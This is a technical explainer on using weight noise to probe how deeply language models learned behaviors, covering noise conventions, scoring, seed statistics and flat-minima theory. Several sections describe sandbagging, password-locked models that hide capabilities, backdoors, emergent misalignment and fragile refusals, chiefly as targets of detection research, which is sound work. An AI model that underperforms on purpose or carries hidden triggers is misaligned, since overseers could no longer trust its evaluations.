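# Weight Noise Robustness as a Test of How Deeply a Behavior Was Learned

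## What the weight noise test is meant to reveal

Weight noise is a set of random numbers that a researcher adds to the parameters of a trained neural network without training it further. In the weight noise test, the researcher adds noise to a copy of a model, then asks the copy and the original the same questions to see which behaviors survive. The researcher repeats the comparison with more noise until the copy produces nothing coherent. The test is based on the idea that the order in which behaviors fail provides information about how the model learned them.

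The damaged copy has weights θ′ = θ + ε, where θ is the list of original weights and each number in ε is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. Each draw of ε is called a seed. Two seeds at the same scale can do different damage, so researchers usually try several. A behavior's noise tolerance is how large σ can get before the behavior degrades by a stated amount. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, ran the test on a range of chat models and stopped at σ = 0.01 because the models became incoherent beyond it.

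### How a language model holds and displays what it learned

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The network computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to lower the loss.

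Weight noise shifts all the logits somewhat. Whether a shift changes the answer depends on the margin, the gap between the correct answer's logit and those of its competitors. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5.0 and the runner-up 4.8. Noise that reduces this margin by 0.3 changes the answer. If the correct answer's logit were 9.0, the same noise would leave the answer unchanged.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large corpus of text, which teaches it grammar, facts and general skills. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A chat model's habit of refusing dangerous requests usually comes from fine-tuning.

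A model can have a capability without displaying it. Developers fine-tune a password-locked model to solve, for example, mathematics problems only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, it fails a mathematics exam that it has the ability to pass. Evaluators cannot distinguish it from a model that never learned mathematics by the exam score alone.

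### Where the method came from

Engineers originally added noise to weights during training to produce better networks, partly because analog chips store and multiply numbers imprecisely. In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, a paper from the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards trained small layered networks while randomly changing each weight T by up to 40% of its own size. They calculated that small noise of relative size Δ adds a penalty to the loss proportional to Δ²T²(∂o/∂T)², summed over all the weights, where ∂o/∂T is how strongly an output o responds to the weight T. The penalty is large when the output depends heavily on a few weights, so training moves toward solutions that spread this dependence over many weights. This is a form of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

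Their simulations agreed with the calculation, even at noise levels where, they noted, the approximation no longer holds quantitatively. They trained 35 networks at each noise level, then randomly removed up to a quarter of the connections. Networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly. They also did better on new data. Accuracy at telling eyes from other patches of unfamiliar faces rose from 67.9% without training noise to 75.4% at the highest noise level.

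In this early result, robustness to damage went together with better generalization, which is encouraging for the test. But Murray and Edwards produced the robustness by changing the training recipe while keeping the task and the data the same, so a behavior may be fragile only because nobody trained it to be robust. Hardware is also still a motive for using weight noise, as in *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), which uses it to simulate the errors of analog chips running language models.

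Researchers have deliberately damaged trained networks for about as long. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, put faults into the trained weights of an early network design. More generalization made the network less sensitive to lost weights and more sensitive to weights stuck at their extreme value. Psychologists were also damaging networks to imitate brain injury, work that Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) survey in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. In one of the earliest examples, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to read words, damaged it, and obtained errors like those of people with acquired dyslexia. Others later added Gaussian noise to the weights. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) continues this work on language models, with weight noise preferred to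 cutting out parts because the damage can increase gradually.

### Four meanings of "deeply learned"

People who call a behavior deeply learned may have any of four properties in mind, and researchers measure each of them differently.

One is age, meaning how long ago in training the model acquired the behavior. A behavior from early pretraining is older than one from recent fine-tuning. Age can leave its own trace inside a network. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned in six successive stages. The researchers averaged the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while it reads) for test material from each stage, and the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A position on that line shows when the model learned something, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to remove.

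Difficulty of removal, or entrenchment, is how much further training it takes to get rid of a behavior. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to carry backdoors, which are unwanted actions that a model performs only when a particular trigger appears. They then fine-tuned each model again to install a different backdoor. Across 115 such experiments, the second round erased the original behavior about 56% of the time and left it fully intact in 15 cases. Nearly all of the original behaviors had worked almost perfectly before the second round, so they would have scored about the same on a performance test.

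A third property is breadth of support, or how much else in the model a behavior connects with. A shallow behavior rests on a small or narrow change to what the model would otherwise do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. Editing the weights directly, a sentence at a time, often installed a single aspect of the claim and failed to carry over to related questions. Another method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents from a world in which the claim was true. That model applied the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Slocum and colleagues count this carry-over as one part of "belief depth", along with resistance to challenge and similarity to genuine knowledge inside the network.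 *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later adopted the same three measures. The measures do not always match. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The last property is generality, as opposed to memorization. A network that has learned to add can answer new sums, unlike one that has only memorized a list of them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated tasks. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had fit the training examples. The researchers named this delayed jump grokking.

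In grokking, a model memorizes before it generalizes, so the older solution is the less general one. Something similar happens when models learn ordinary language. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small models of 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested them on pairs of minimally different sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They divided the pairs by whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six sets of pairs that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on the seen phrases earlier than on the unseen ones. Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced as long a delay. The training text may have contained related constructions, so the unseen phrases may not have been entirely new to the models. Even so, the models first learned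 something tied to particular wording and learned the general rule later. If a noise test then found the general rule more robust, that would support "deep means general" and count against "deep means early".

### Two inferences from noise

If a behavior fails when only a little noise is added to the weights, researchers infer that it was learned shallowly. If noise instead improves a model's performance, they infer that something fragile was holding that performance down.

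Some direct evidence supports the inference from failure. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares two models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced a model that also gave malicious or harmful answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. To get a model that misbehaved only on medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for any change in its behavior on other subjects. When they added noise to the weights introduced by fine-tuning, the narrow model's loss rose faster than the general model's. When they dropped the penalty and kept training, the narrow model turned into the general one. The broader misbehavior was therefore also more noise-tolerant and more persistent. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper from the same project, also reports that the general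 version is more robust to perturbation. How persistent such misbehavior is in general remains disputed. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it appeared and disappeared with changes to details as superficial as the length of the training answers.

That comparison was unusually clean because both versions came from the same model and the same medical data. Inferring which of two different behaviors was learned more deeply requires more assumptions, most obviously that their scores are comparable. If noise lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 95%, accuracy on a one-step question drops by four percentage points, while accuracy on a task that requires ten correct steps drops from about 90% to 60%, even though the model may have learned every step equally well. Differences in margin distort the comparison in the same way.

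If "deep" means entrenched, the test also requires random noise to do roughly what further training does, and often it does not. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions. The models' refusals of harmful requests held steady up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Yet other researchers had already undermined the refusals of one of the four, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, so its refusals tolerate a fair amount of noise but are barely entrenched. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction chosen to change the behavior, and a random change to billions of weights will almost never be in that direction.

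The order in which behaviors fail can also come from the data. Guest and colleagues reran a simulation in which weight noise had impaired a network's naming of animals more than its naming of artifacts, while cutting connections had impaired both. Earlier researchers thought this contrast reflected two kinds of brain disease. Guest and colleagues reproduced it with one set of training items and traced it to statistical properties of that set, such as how many features the items in each category had. With another set, cutting connections impaired the naming of artifacts more than the naming of animals. In a second network, which modeled routine sequences of actions, nearly every kind of damage had the same effect. A ranking of behaviors by noise tolerance is therefore more reliable if it holds when the test items and the type of damage change.

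The inference from improvement matters most for sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, caused by the developer or by the model itself. Tice and colleagues, who used noise to look for sandbagging, base their method on two principles. Except in very rare cases, noise should not substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. In a sandbagging model, noise will sometimes disrupt the underperformance while leaving other abilities partly intact. The inference therefore requires the suppressing mechanism to break at a noise level that the hidden ability survives. It is more modest than the inference from failure, because it only compares how well the suppression and the ability withstand noise within one model, not when or how the model learned them. A score that doesn't rise also does not rule out sandbagging, since the suppression may be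 as robust as the ability.

A higher score under noise can also be misleading. Suppose a model follows an instruction to answer four-option questions wrongly and scores 5%. Noise that made its choices random would raise the score to about 25%, so only a score above 25% is evidence of a hidden ability. Even such a score would not show that the noise disrupted something learned through recent or narrow training. In this example, the noise disrupts the model's ability to follow an unusual instruction, which relies on general skills the model may have learned much earlier.

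## How noise is added and its effect measured

A researcher running the weight noise test first chooses which weights to disturb. Disturbing all of them tests the whole model, but many studies leave some out. *Beyond Autoregression* adds noise to the linear layers, which hold most of a language model's weights, but not to the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) or the final layer that produces the logits. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) disturbed only the text-handling part of a model that reads both images and text. Researchers can also add noise to a single layer to find out whether a behavior depends on that layer.

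A seed number then determines all the noise, so anyone with the seed can recreate the same damaged copy of the model. The noise stays fixed while that copy answers every question. Redrawing it for each token would show how fluctuating errors affect a model rather than how one damaged copy behaves.

The researcher then increases σ from small values to large ones. A forum post, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, describes a convenient way to do this. For each seed, the author drew one list of random numbers and multiplied it by larger and larger factors, so that the noised copies of the model lay on a straight line from the original weights. If the noise were redrawn at every σ, a change in score could come from the new draw rather than the larger σ. The author scored each copy on 350 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but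 was not entirely sure that the code reused the noise as intended.

Gan and Isola found this kind of mistake in their own code. The code restarted the random number generator for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), so tensors of the same shape received identical noise. When they reran one experiment with independent noise, test accuracy was 55.6% instead of 54.0%, so the mistake made little difference there.

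### Why the same σ can do different damage

The simplest convention is absolute noise, the form described earlier, with the same σ for every weight w:

w′ = w + σz,

where z is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gan and Isola used this form, as did Tice and colleagues.

The same σ is a larger disturbance to a model with smaller weights. Suppose one model's weights are typically about 0.02 in size and another's about 0.1. Each layer computes sums of inputs multiplied by weights, so noise with σ = 0.01 adds a random sum about half as large as the original in the first model, but only a tenth as large in the second. If both models lose half their score at this σ, they look equally robust, but the first has withstood five times as much noise relative to its weights. In some networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes how much absolute noise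 the model tolerates without changing any of its outputs.

The problem is smaller when two behaviors belong to the same model, because both can be tested on the same noisy copies. It remains, though, since absolute noise does the most harm to the layers with the smallest weights, and a behavior may fail early because it depends on one of those layers.

One remedy is to scale the noise to each tensor:

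w′ = w + σsz,

where s is the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this form to make models of different scales more comparable. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) instead scales the noise to the spread that the weights had at initialization, before any training. The two choices diverge as training goes on. If a tensor's weights grow, the first convention adds more noise and the second does not.

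Multiplicative noise scales with each individual weight:

w′ = w(1 + σz).

With multiplicative noise, σ = 0.1 means that a weight typically changes by about 10% of its size. A weight of zero never changes, so some researchers add a small absolute term, which doesn't depend on the weight's size. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses noise with a standard deviation of α(10|w| + 1), where w is the weight and α sets the overall noise level. This noise is nearly absolute for weights much smaller than 0.1 and nearly multiplicative for weights much larger than 0.1.

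In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) applied very strong multiplicative noise to small parts of a model. They had LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model whose language part has 13 billion weights, name the pictures in a clinical test for aphasia. In each condition, they chose one of the 40 layers and between 10% and 100% of its units, then disturbed those units' weights with σ between 1.1 and 2.0. About 18% of the disturbed weights change sign at σ = 1.1, and about 31% do at σ = 2.0. The mildest conditions lowered the rate of correct names by only 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the other 39 layers were intact. The most severe left 10% to 25% of the names correct. They chose this noise partly because it preserves the statistical structure of the activations and can be applied to one layer at a time.

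Yang and colleagues repeated every condition with 50 seeds, for about 37 million naming attempts in all. The damaged model tended to fail on the same pictures as 88 people with aphasia. Across 175 pictures the rank correlation was about 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the undamaged model, and it was highest when the noise was added to a layer just past the middle. The order of failures therefore contained information that the undamaged model's scores did not. The researchers attribute the resemblance to competition between words of similar meaning, which has more to do with margin than with when the model learned a word.

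Low-rank noise, which Tice and colleagues also describe, changes a whole matrix of weights W through two thin random matrices. In a general form,

W′ = W + (σ/√r)UVᵀ,

where U and V have r columns of standard Gaussian numbers. Each weight moves by about as much as under absolute noise, but the changes all lie in r directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, the noise consists of about 131,000 independent numbers instead of 16.8 million. Its effect on the most affected inputs is roughly eight times as large as that of ordinary noise with the same σ, so results depend more on the seed.

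Low-rank noise resembles the weight update in LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. Researchers can also add noise directly to B and A. The resulting change in the model then depends on how large B and A became during fine-tuning, so comparing two fine-tuned behaviors can raise the same scale problem as comparing two models.

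A value of σ means little unless we know whether the noise was absolute or multiplicative. Gan and Isola used absolute noise with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, and *Beyond Autoregression* used multiplicative noise with σ up to 0.3. This difference in σ does not mean that one set of models was a hundred times as robust as the other.

### Reducing a curve to a number

A sweep produces a curve of score against σ for each behavior. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) gives an idea of its likely shape, although the noise there went into a model's activations and not its weights. Accuracy held fairly steady under small amounts of noise, then fell steeply and leveled off near chance. An S-shaped curve fitted the results closely for every model. One formula for such a curve is

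score(σ) = c + (a − c) / (1 + (σ/h)ᵏ),

where a is the clean score, c is the score from guessing, and k sets how steep the fall is. At σ = h, the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. This half-score σ is a natural summary of noise tolerance.

Halving the raw score instead can set a meaningless threshold. On a test with four options per question, a model with a clean score of 45% would have to fall to 22.5%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A copy with no knowledge left would therefore still count as having kept more than half of its score.

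Another summary is basin width, the largest noise level σ at which the score stays close to its clean value. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses a version from generalization research, the largest σ that keeps the expected training loss at or below 0.1. A fixed limit suits classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, but language models usually have a much higher loss even without noise. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) avoids this problem by describing the limit as a bounded increase in the loss.

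*Beyond Autoregression* applies a provisional limit of 2% to two kinds of small language model. Autoregressive models, the usual kind, write one token after another. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds, leaving uncertain tokens for later. With 45 million weights, the autoregressive model stayed within this limit for noise up to σ = 0.19, and the diffusion model up to 0.27. With 125 million weights, the figures were 0.28 and 0.58.

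Basin width and half-score σ can rank behaviors in opposite orders. Suppose a model's refusals hold steady until σ = 0.004 and vanish by 0.006, while its mathematics score starts to fall at 0.001 but is not halved until 0.007. The refusals have the wider basin, but the mathematics has the higher half-score σ. Anyone claiming that one behavior outlasts another needs to state which summary they used, and the claim is more convincing if both agree. Studies of basins in pretrained and fine-tuned models depend heavily on the choice of summary.

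Researchers looking for hidden capabilities want to know whether noise can raise the score, so they use a third summary, the best score that any noised copy reaches. Tice and colleagues divide this best score by the clean score to get an improvement ratio. Both numbers depend on how many copies the researcher tries.

### Scoring by likelihood and by generated answers

There are two common ways to get a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In generation scoring, the model writes a response and a program extracts the answer from it. In likelihood scoring, as described in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), the evaluator appends each option's letter to the prompt in turn, runs the resulting texts through the model without generating a response, and takes the option whose text has the highest average log-probability.

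Noise harms generation in ways that likelihood scoring cannot detect. An autoregressive model reads its own earlier tokens, so one wrong token can cause errors in everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* tests this explanation on diffusion models, where the time at which the model settles a token can vary. It holds the noise fixed and forces the model to settle a token either at the start or eight rounds later. In the 45-million-weight model, the error rate in the later text was 0.835 after the early decision and 0.265 after the late one. Early errors spread, although other factors may also affect how well each kind of model tolerates noise.

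The score also depends on the answer's format. A noised copy's correct answer may be marked wrong because it isn't where the scoring program looks. Some of Gan and Isola's noised copies scored higher than the original partly because they used the expected format where the original had not.

Badkur and Dak found that the gap between the two methods can be large. In a small 2026 preprint on Zenodo, they added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tensor by tensor and tested four families of capabilities. Their σ is presumably relative to the spread of each tensor, since as an absolute value it would be far above the 0.01 at which Tice and colleagues' models became incoherent.

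At σ = 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its performance on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length, but only 45.1% on GSM8K. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.033). Compounding errors could explain it, because a GSM8K problem usually takes several steps. Five steps, each 85% as reliable as before, would leave about 44% of the original performance. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned mathematics less deeply than instruction-following.

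Badkur and Dak then added noise to individual parts of the model. At first, different types of capability seemed to depend on different parts. To check this, they scored the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, both by likelihood and by the answers it wrote. They added noise only to the attention weights of layer 29, with σ = 2.0. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.) The model kept 47.4% by likelihood but 4.4% when it had to write an answer, and the program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the responses. The apparent difference between capabilities came from how they were scored. Badkur and Dak conclude that likelihood scores are not enough to establish that a model still generates useful answers after its weights are modified.

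Both figures are imperfect measures of remaining knowledge. Likelihood scoring always selects one of the four options, so a model that has lost everything still gets about 25% right. If its clean accuracy was 68%, it would appear to have kept 37%, which is not far below the measured 47.4%. Generation scoring counts an unreadable response as wrong, so its floor is near zero, and the 4.4% mostly reflects a failure to produce readable answers. Studies should therefore use likelihood accuracy above chance to test whether knowledge survives noise, and score generated answers to test whether a behavior does. They should not compare one behavior scored by likelihood with another scored by generation.

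Likelihood can also detect smaller effects than accuracy can. Noise can lower the probability of the right answer well before it changes any answers, and accuracy changes only when an answer does. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* scores small models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, because it is smoother and less noisy than accuracy.

Badkur and Dak also found that refusal of harmful requests varied more between seeds than capabilities did. The refusal score had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 67.6%, compared with less than 13% for the capabilities. If the mean refusal rate were 50%, a typical seed would be about 34 percentage points away from it, so some damaged copies would refuse most harmful requests and others very few. Averaging over seeds hides this variation, and testing a single seed could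 make the refusals look either robust or fragile. However, a low mean can also produce a high coefficient, and the coefficient may differ in other models.

### How picking the best copy inflates a score

Every measured score includes some random error, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's true accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% and each evaluation uses 200 questions. The standard deviation of each score is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent results from a Gaussian distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 evaluations will average about 59%. That is 1.18 times the true accuracy, although the model has not improved.

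The ratio is worse for a weak model. In general it is about

1 + m√((1 − p) / (pn)),

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions, and m is the expected maximum in standard deviations, about 2.5 for 100 tries. When p is 5%, the ratio comes to about 1.8. This matters for sandbagging because a model that underperforms has a low clean score, so luck alone can make it appear to recover much of a hidden ability. More tries make it worse: with 5,000 independent evaluations, the number of noised copies in Gan and Isola's main experiments, the best score at a true accuracy of 50% would average about 63%.

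Noised copies of one model are not independent, however, which reduces the inflation. They start from the same weights, so they mostly get the same questions right. Suppose that 80 of the 200 questions have such large margins that every copy answers them correctly, another 80 are so hard that every copy fails, and each copy has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. The standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 1.6 percentage points, the best of 100 copies averages about 54%, and the ratio drops to 1.08. The inflation therefore depends on how many questions are near the point where noise changes the answer.

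Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with some inflation. Their best score rose with the number of seeds they tried, and the ratios for models that were not sandbagging ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. Luck could produce such ratios on their small question sets, but it is much less likely to produce a several-fold improvement over a clean score that was not close to zero.

### Controls

Behaviors and models being compared should start from similar clean scores. In a test on analog chips in *Beyond Autoregression*, noise lowered the GSM8K score of the autoregressive Llama-3-8B from 74.8% to 51.2% and that of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B from 70.2% to 62.8%. Llama-3-8B lost 23.6 percentage points and LLaDA lost 7.4, so the 11.6-point gap between their final scores understates the difference in robustness. Subtracting clean scores corrects for this, but a ten-point drop from 95% may not mean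 the same as a ten-point drop from 40%. It is safer to select questions on which both behaviors start at the same level, ideally with similar margins. The inference code should also match. Yang and colleagues tested four smaller models but declined to compare their detailed error patterns with those of LLaVA-13B because the runs had used different code.

The number of seeds should depend on how much results vary between seeds. The relative uncertainty of an average is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. Reducing it to 10% takes two seeds for a capability that varies by 13%, but about 46 for refusals that vary by 67.6%, as in Badkur and Dak's experiment. Tice and colleagues used five seeds, which would leave an uncertainty of about 30% for a behavior that variable.

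Researchers who select a noised copy for its high score should also test it on questions they didn't use to select it. Gan and Isola used 200 training questions to choose their copies and reported results on separate test questions. They point out that the best training score can never fall as the number of copies grows, so a rise in that score is not evidence of improvement. New questions help show whether a copy has improved or was only lucky, because a lucky copy's score drops back to its true accuracy.

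## Flat minima and the geometry of noise tolerance

For small amounts of noise, the average damage to a behavior depends on the curvature of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Researchers have studied curvature since the 1990s because many of them believed that networks with a gently curving loss also do better on new data. This belief is the main theoretical support for treating noise tolerance as a sign of good learning.

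### How much damage small noise does

Let L(θ) be a model's loss on a test of some behavior, where θ is the list of its N weights. Adding small noise ε changes the loss to approximately

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ.

The number gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes with weight j. The N × N table of these rates is the Hessian, H. Its diagonal entries, H₁₁, H₂₂ and so on, are the curvatures along the individual weights, and their sum is the trace, tr(H).

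Averaging over many seeds removes most of these terms. Each εᵢ has mean zero, so the slope terms average to zero. The noise in one weight is independent of the noise in another, so εᵢεⱼ also averages to zero when i and j differ. That leaves each weight's own curvature, multiplied by the average of εᵢ², which is σ²:

average rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) tr(H).

With a trace of 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.05. Doubling σ quadruples the rise. The trace also equals the sum of the curvatures along any N perpendicular directions, so the formula gives the same answer whether the curvature lies along single weights or along combinations of them.

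The formula holds even if the model isn't at a minimum of L. This matters because training minimizes the loss on the training data, not the loss on a researcher's test of, say, refusals. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of the formula for noise scaled to the weights and shows that the slopes cancel when averaged over the noise. With a single seed, a steep slope can raise or lower the loss by more than the curvature does.

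The approximation fails when the noise is large. Suppose the loss along one weight w is 1 − cos(10w), which has a curvature of 100 at its minimum and never exceeds 2. At σ = 0.01, the formula gives an average rise of 0.005, which is almost exactly right. At σ = 0.1 it gives 0.5, but the true figure is 0.39. At σ = 0.3 it gives 4.5, but the true figure is 0.99. A language model's loss also stops rising like a parabola once the noise has destroyed most of what the model learned. The half-score σ lies in this range, so the trace may not predict it.

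The formula also applies only to smooth losses, and accuracy is not smooth. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that benchmark scores based on generated answers stayed flat over a range of noise and then collapsed, while likelihood-based measures changed smoothly. Within the flat range, a model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct. The noise was already changing the probabilities, as the trace formula predicts, but not by enough to overcome the correct answer's margin over the alternatives.

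### Why flatness looked like a sign of good learning

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Flat Minima* (1997), called a minimum flat if it belongs to a large, unbroken region of weight settings that all give nearly the same error. They argued that networks at such minima are simple, meaning that they take few bits to describe.

Their argument uses the minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp had applied to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that takes the fewest total bits to describe both the model and its errors. A network that memorizes its data makes few errors, but its weights take many bits to describe.

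Noise tolerance shortens that description. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss hardly changes while the weight stays within 0.1 of its trained value. Ten intervals of width 0.2 cover the whole range, so specifying the right one takes about 3.3 bits. If the weight has to be within 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals, and specifying the right one takes about 10 bits. Halving the tolerance adds one bit per weight. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's condition that a minimum should be equally flat along each weight to guarantee a short description.

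A simpler intuition is that the loss surface for new data is slightly shifted from the one for the training data. After a small shift, a network in a wide valley still has a low loss, while one in a narrow valley may end up on the slope. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network that is flat in its weights also responds smoothly to changes in its inputs, which limits its errors on new inputs close to the training examples. The two are linked because the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a small change to W affects the product much as a small change to x does.

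PAC-Bayes theory gives a guarantee for the noised network itself. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the researcher fixes a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ around the initial weights θ₀. After training, the researcher centers the same Gaussian on the trained weights θ, which describes exactly the noised copies in a weight noise test. For n training examples, one standard form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

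average test error of noised copies ≤ average training error of noised copies + √[(‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

The first term under the root measures how far training moved the weights relative to the size of the noise. Suppose n is 50,000 and the weights moved a total distance of 10. With σ = 0.1, the root is about 0.22. With σ = 0.01, it is about 2.2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A larger σ shrinks this term but usually raises the training error of the noised copies, so networks that tolerate a lot of noise get the best guarantees. The basin width measure comes from this trade-off.

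However, such a bound is only an upper limit, so a network with a limit of 50% may still make fewer errors than one with a limit of 30%. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that another quantity from generalization bounds, the VC dimension, typically correlates with generalization in the opposite direction from the one its bound suggests. For the networks it studies, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also derives a level of the trace above which any bound that depends on the trace alone guarantees nothing.

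### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that two networks can compute the same function yet differ greatly in flatness. The argument uses ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so doubling the weights before it and halving the weights after it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

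The smallest example has two weights, w and a:

f(x) = a · max(0, wx).

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With w = a = 1, the network fits the example perfectly. The curvature is a² along w and w² along a, so the trace is 2. With w = 10 and a = 0.1, the network gives the same output as before for every x, but the trace is 0.01 + 100 = 100.01. Noise with σ = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0001 in the first network and by 0.005 in the second.

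Dinh and colleagues proved that the same rescaling trick works on larger ReLU networks. Rescaling any minimum where the Hessian is not zero can give another minimum that computes the same function but where the loss has an arbitrarily large maximum curvature. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition of flatness fails differently, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. The rescaled versions of a minimum, with their surroundings, form a connected region of infinite volume in which the loss barely changes.

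Dinh and colleagues locate the problem in the Bayesian justification for flat minima, which relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure of how far one probability distribution is from another doesn't depend on how the network is parametrized, but flatness does. The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid for a rescaled network because the distance from the initial weights also changes, but the trace alone no longer indicates how well the network generalizes.

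This matters even when nobody rescales a network on purpose. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that such differences in scale are frequent between models trained with different optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights.

Rescaling a network can reverse which of two behaviors tolerates more noise. Suppose behavior P has a total curvature of 8 in the first layer's weights and 2 in the second's, while behavior Q has 2 and 4. The traces are 10 for P and 6 for Q, so Q tolerates more noise. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's divides first-layer curvature by four and multiplies second-layer curvature by four. The traces become 10 for P and 16.5 for Q, so P now tolerates more noise, although the network's answers haven't changed. Testing both behaviors on the same noised copies does not prevent this reversal.

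### Scale-normalized measures and how well they predict

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to scale the noise to the weights, as multiplicative noise does. The average rise then becomes

(σ²/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

In the two-weight example, the sum is w²a² + a²w², which is 2 for both versions of the network. Rescaling also leaves the sums for P and Q unchanged. Murray and Edwards derived essentially this expression in the early 1990s. For a network that fits its data perfectly under squared error, Hᵢᵢ is the average squared sensitivity of the output to weight i, so each term of the sum has the same form as their penalty. Andriushchenko and colleagues study this average-case measure and a related worst-case measure under the name adaptive sharpness.

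Scaling the noise to each weight does not remove every ambiguity. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention depends on the product of two matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse can mix weights together as well as rescale them, yet it leaves the product unchanged. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) points out that LoRA's two thin matrices have the same ambiguity. Noise added directly to those matrices can therefore damage one fine-tuned model more than another that behaves identically.

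Once a classifier gets every training example right, making it more confident by enlarging its logits lowers both its loss and its adaptive sharpness without changing any answer. Some researchers therefore normalize the logits as well. Others use the Fisher information to measure distance between networks by how much their predictions differ. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) shows that sharpness measured this way, unlike the trace, stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

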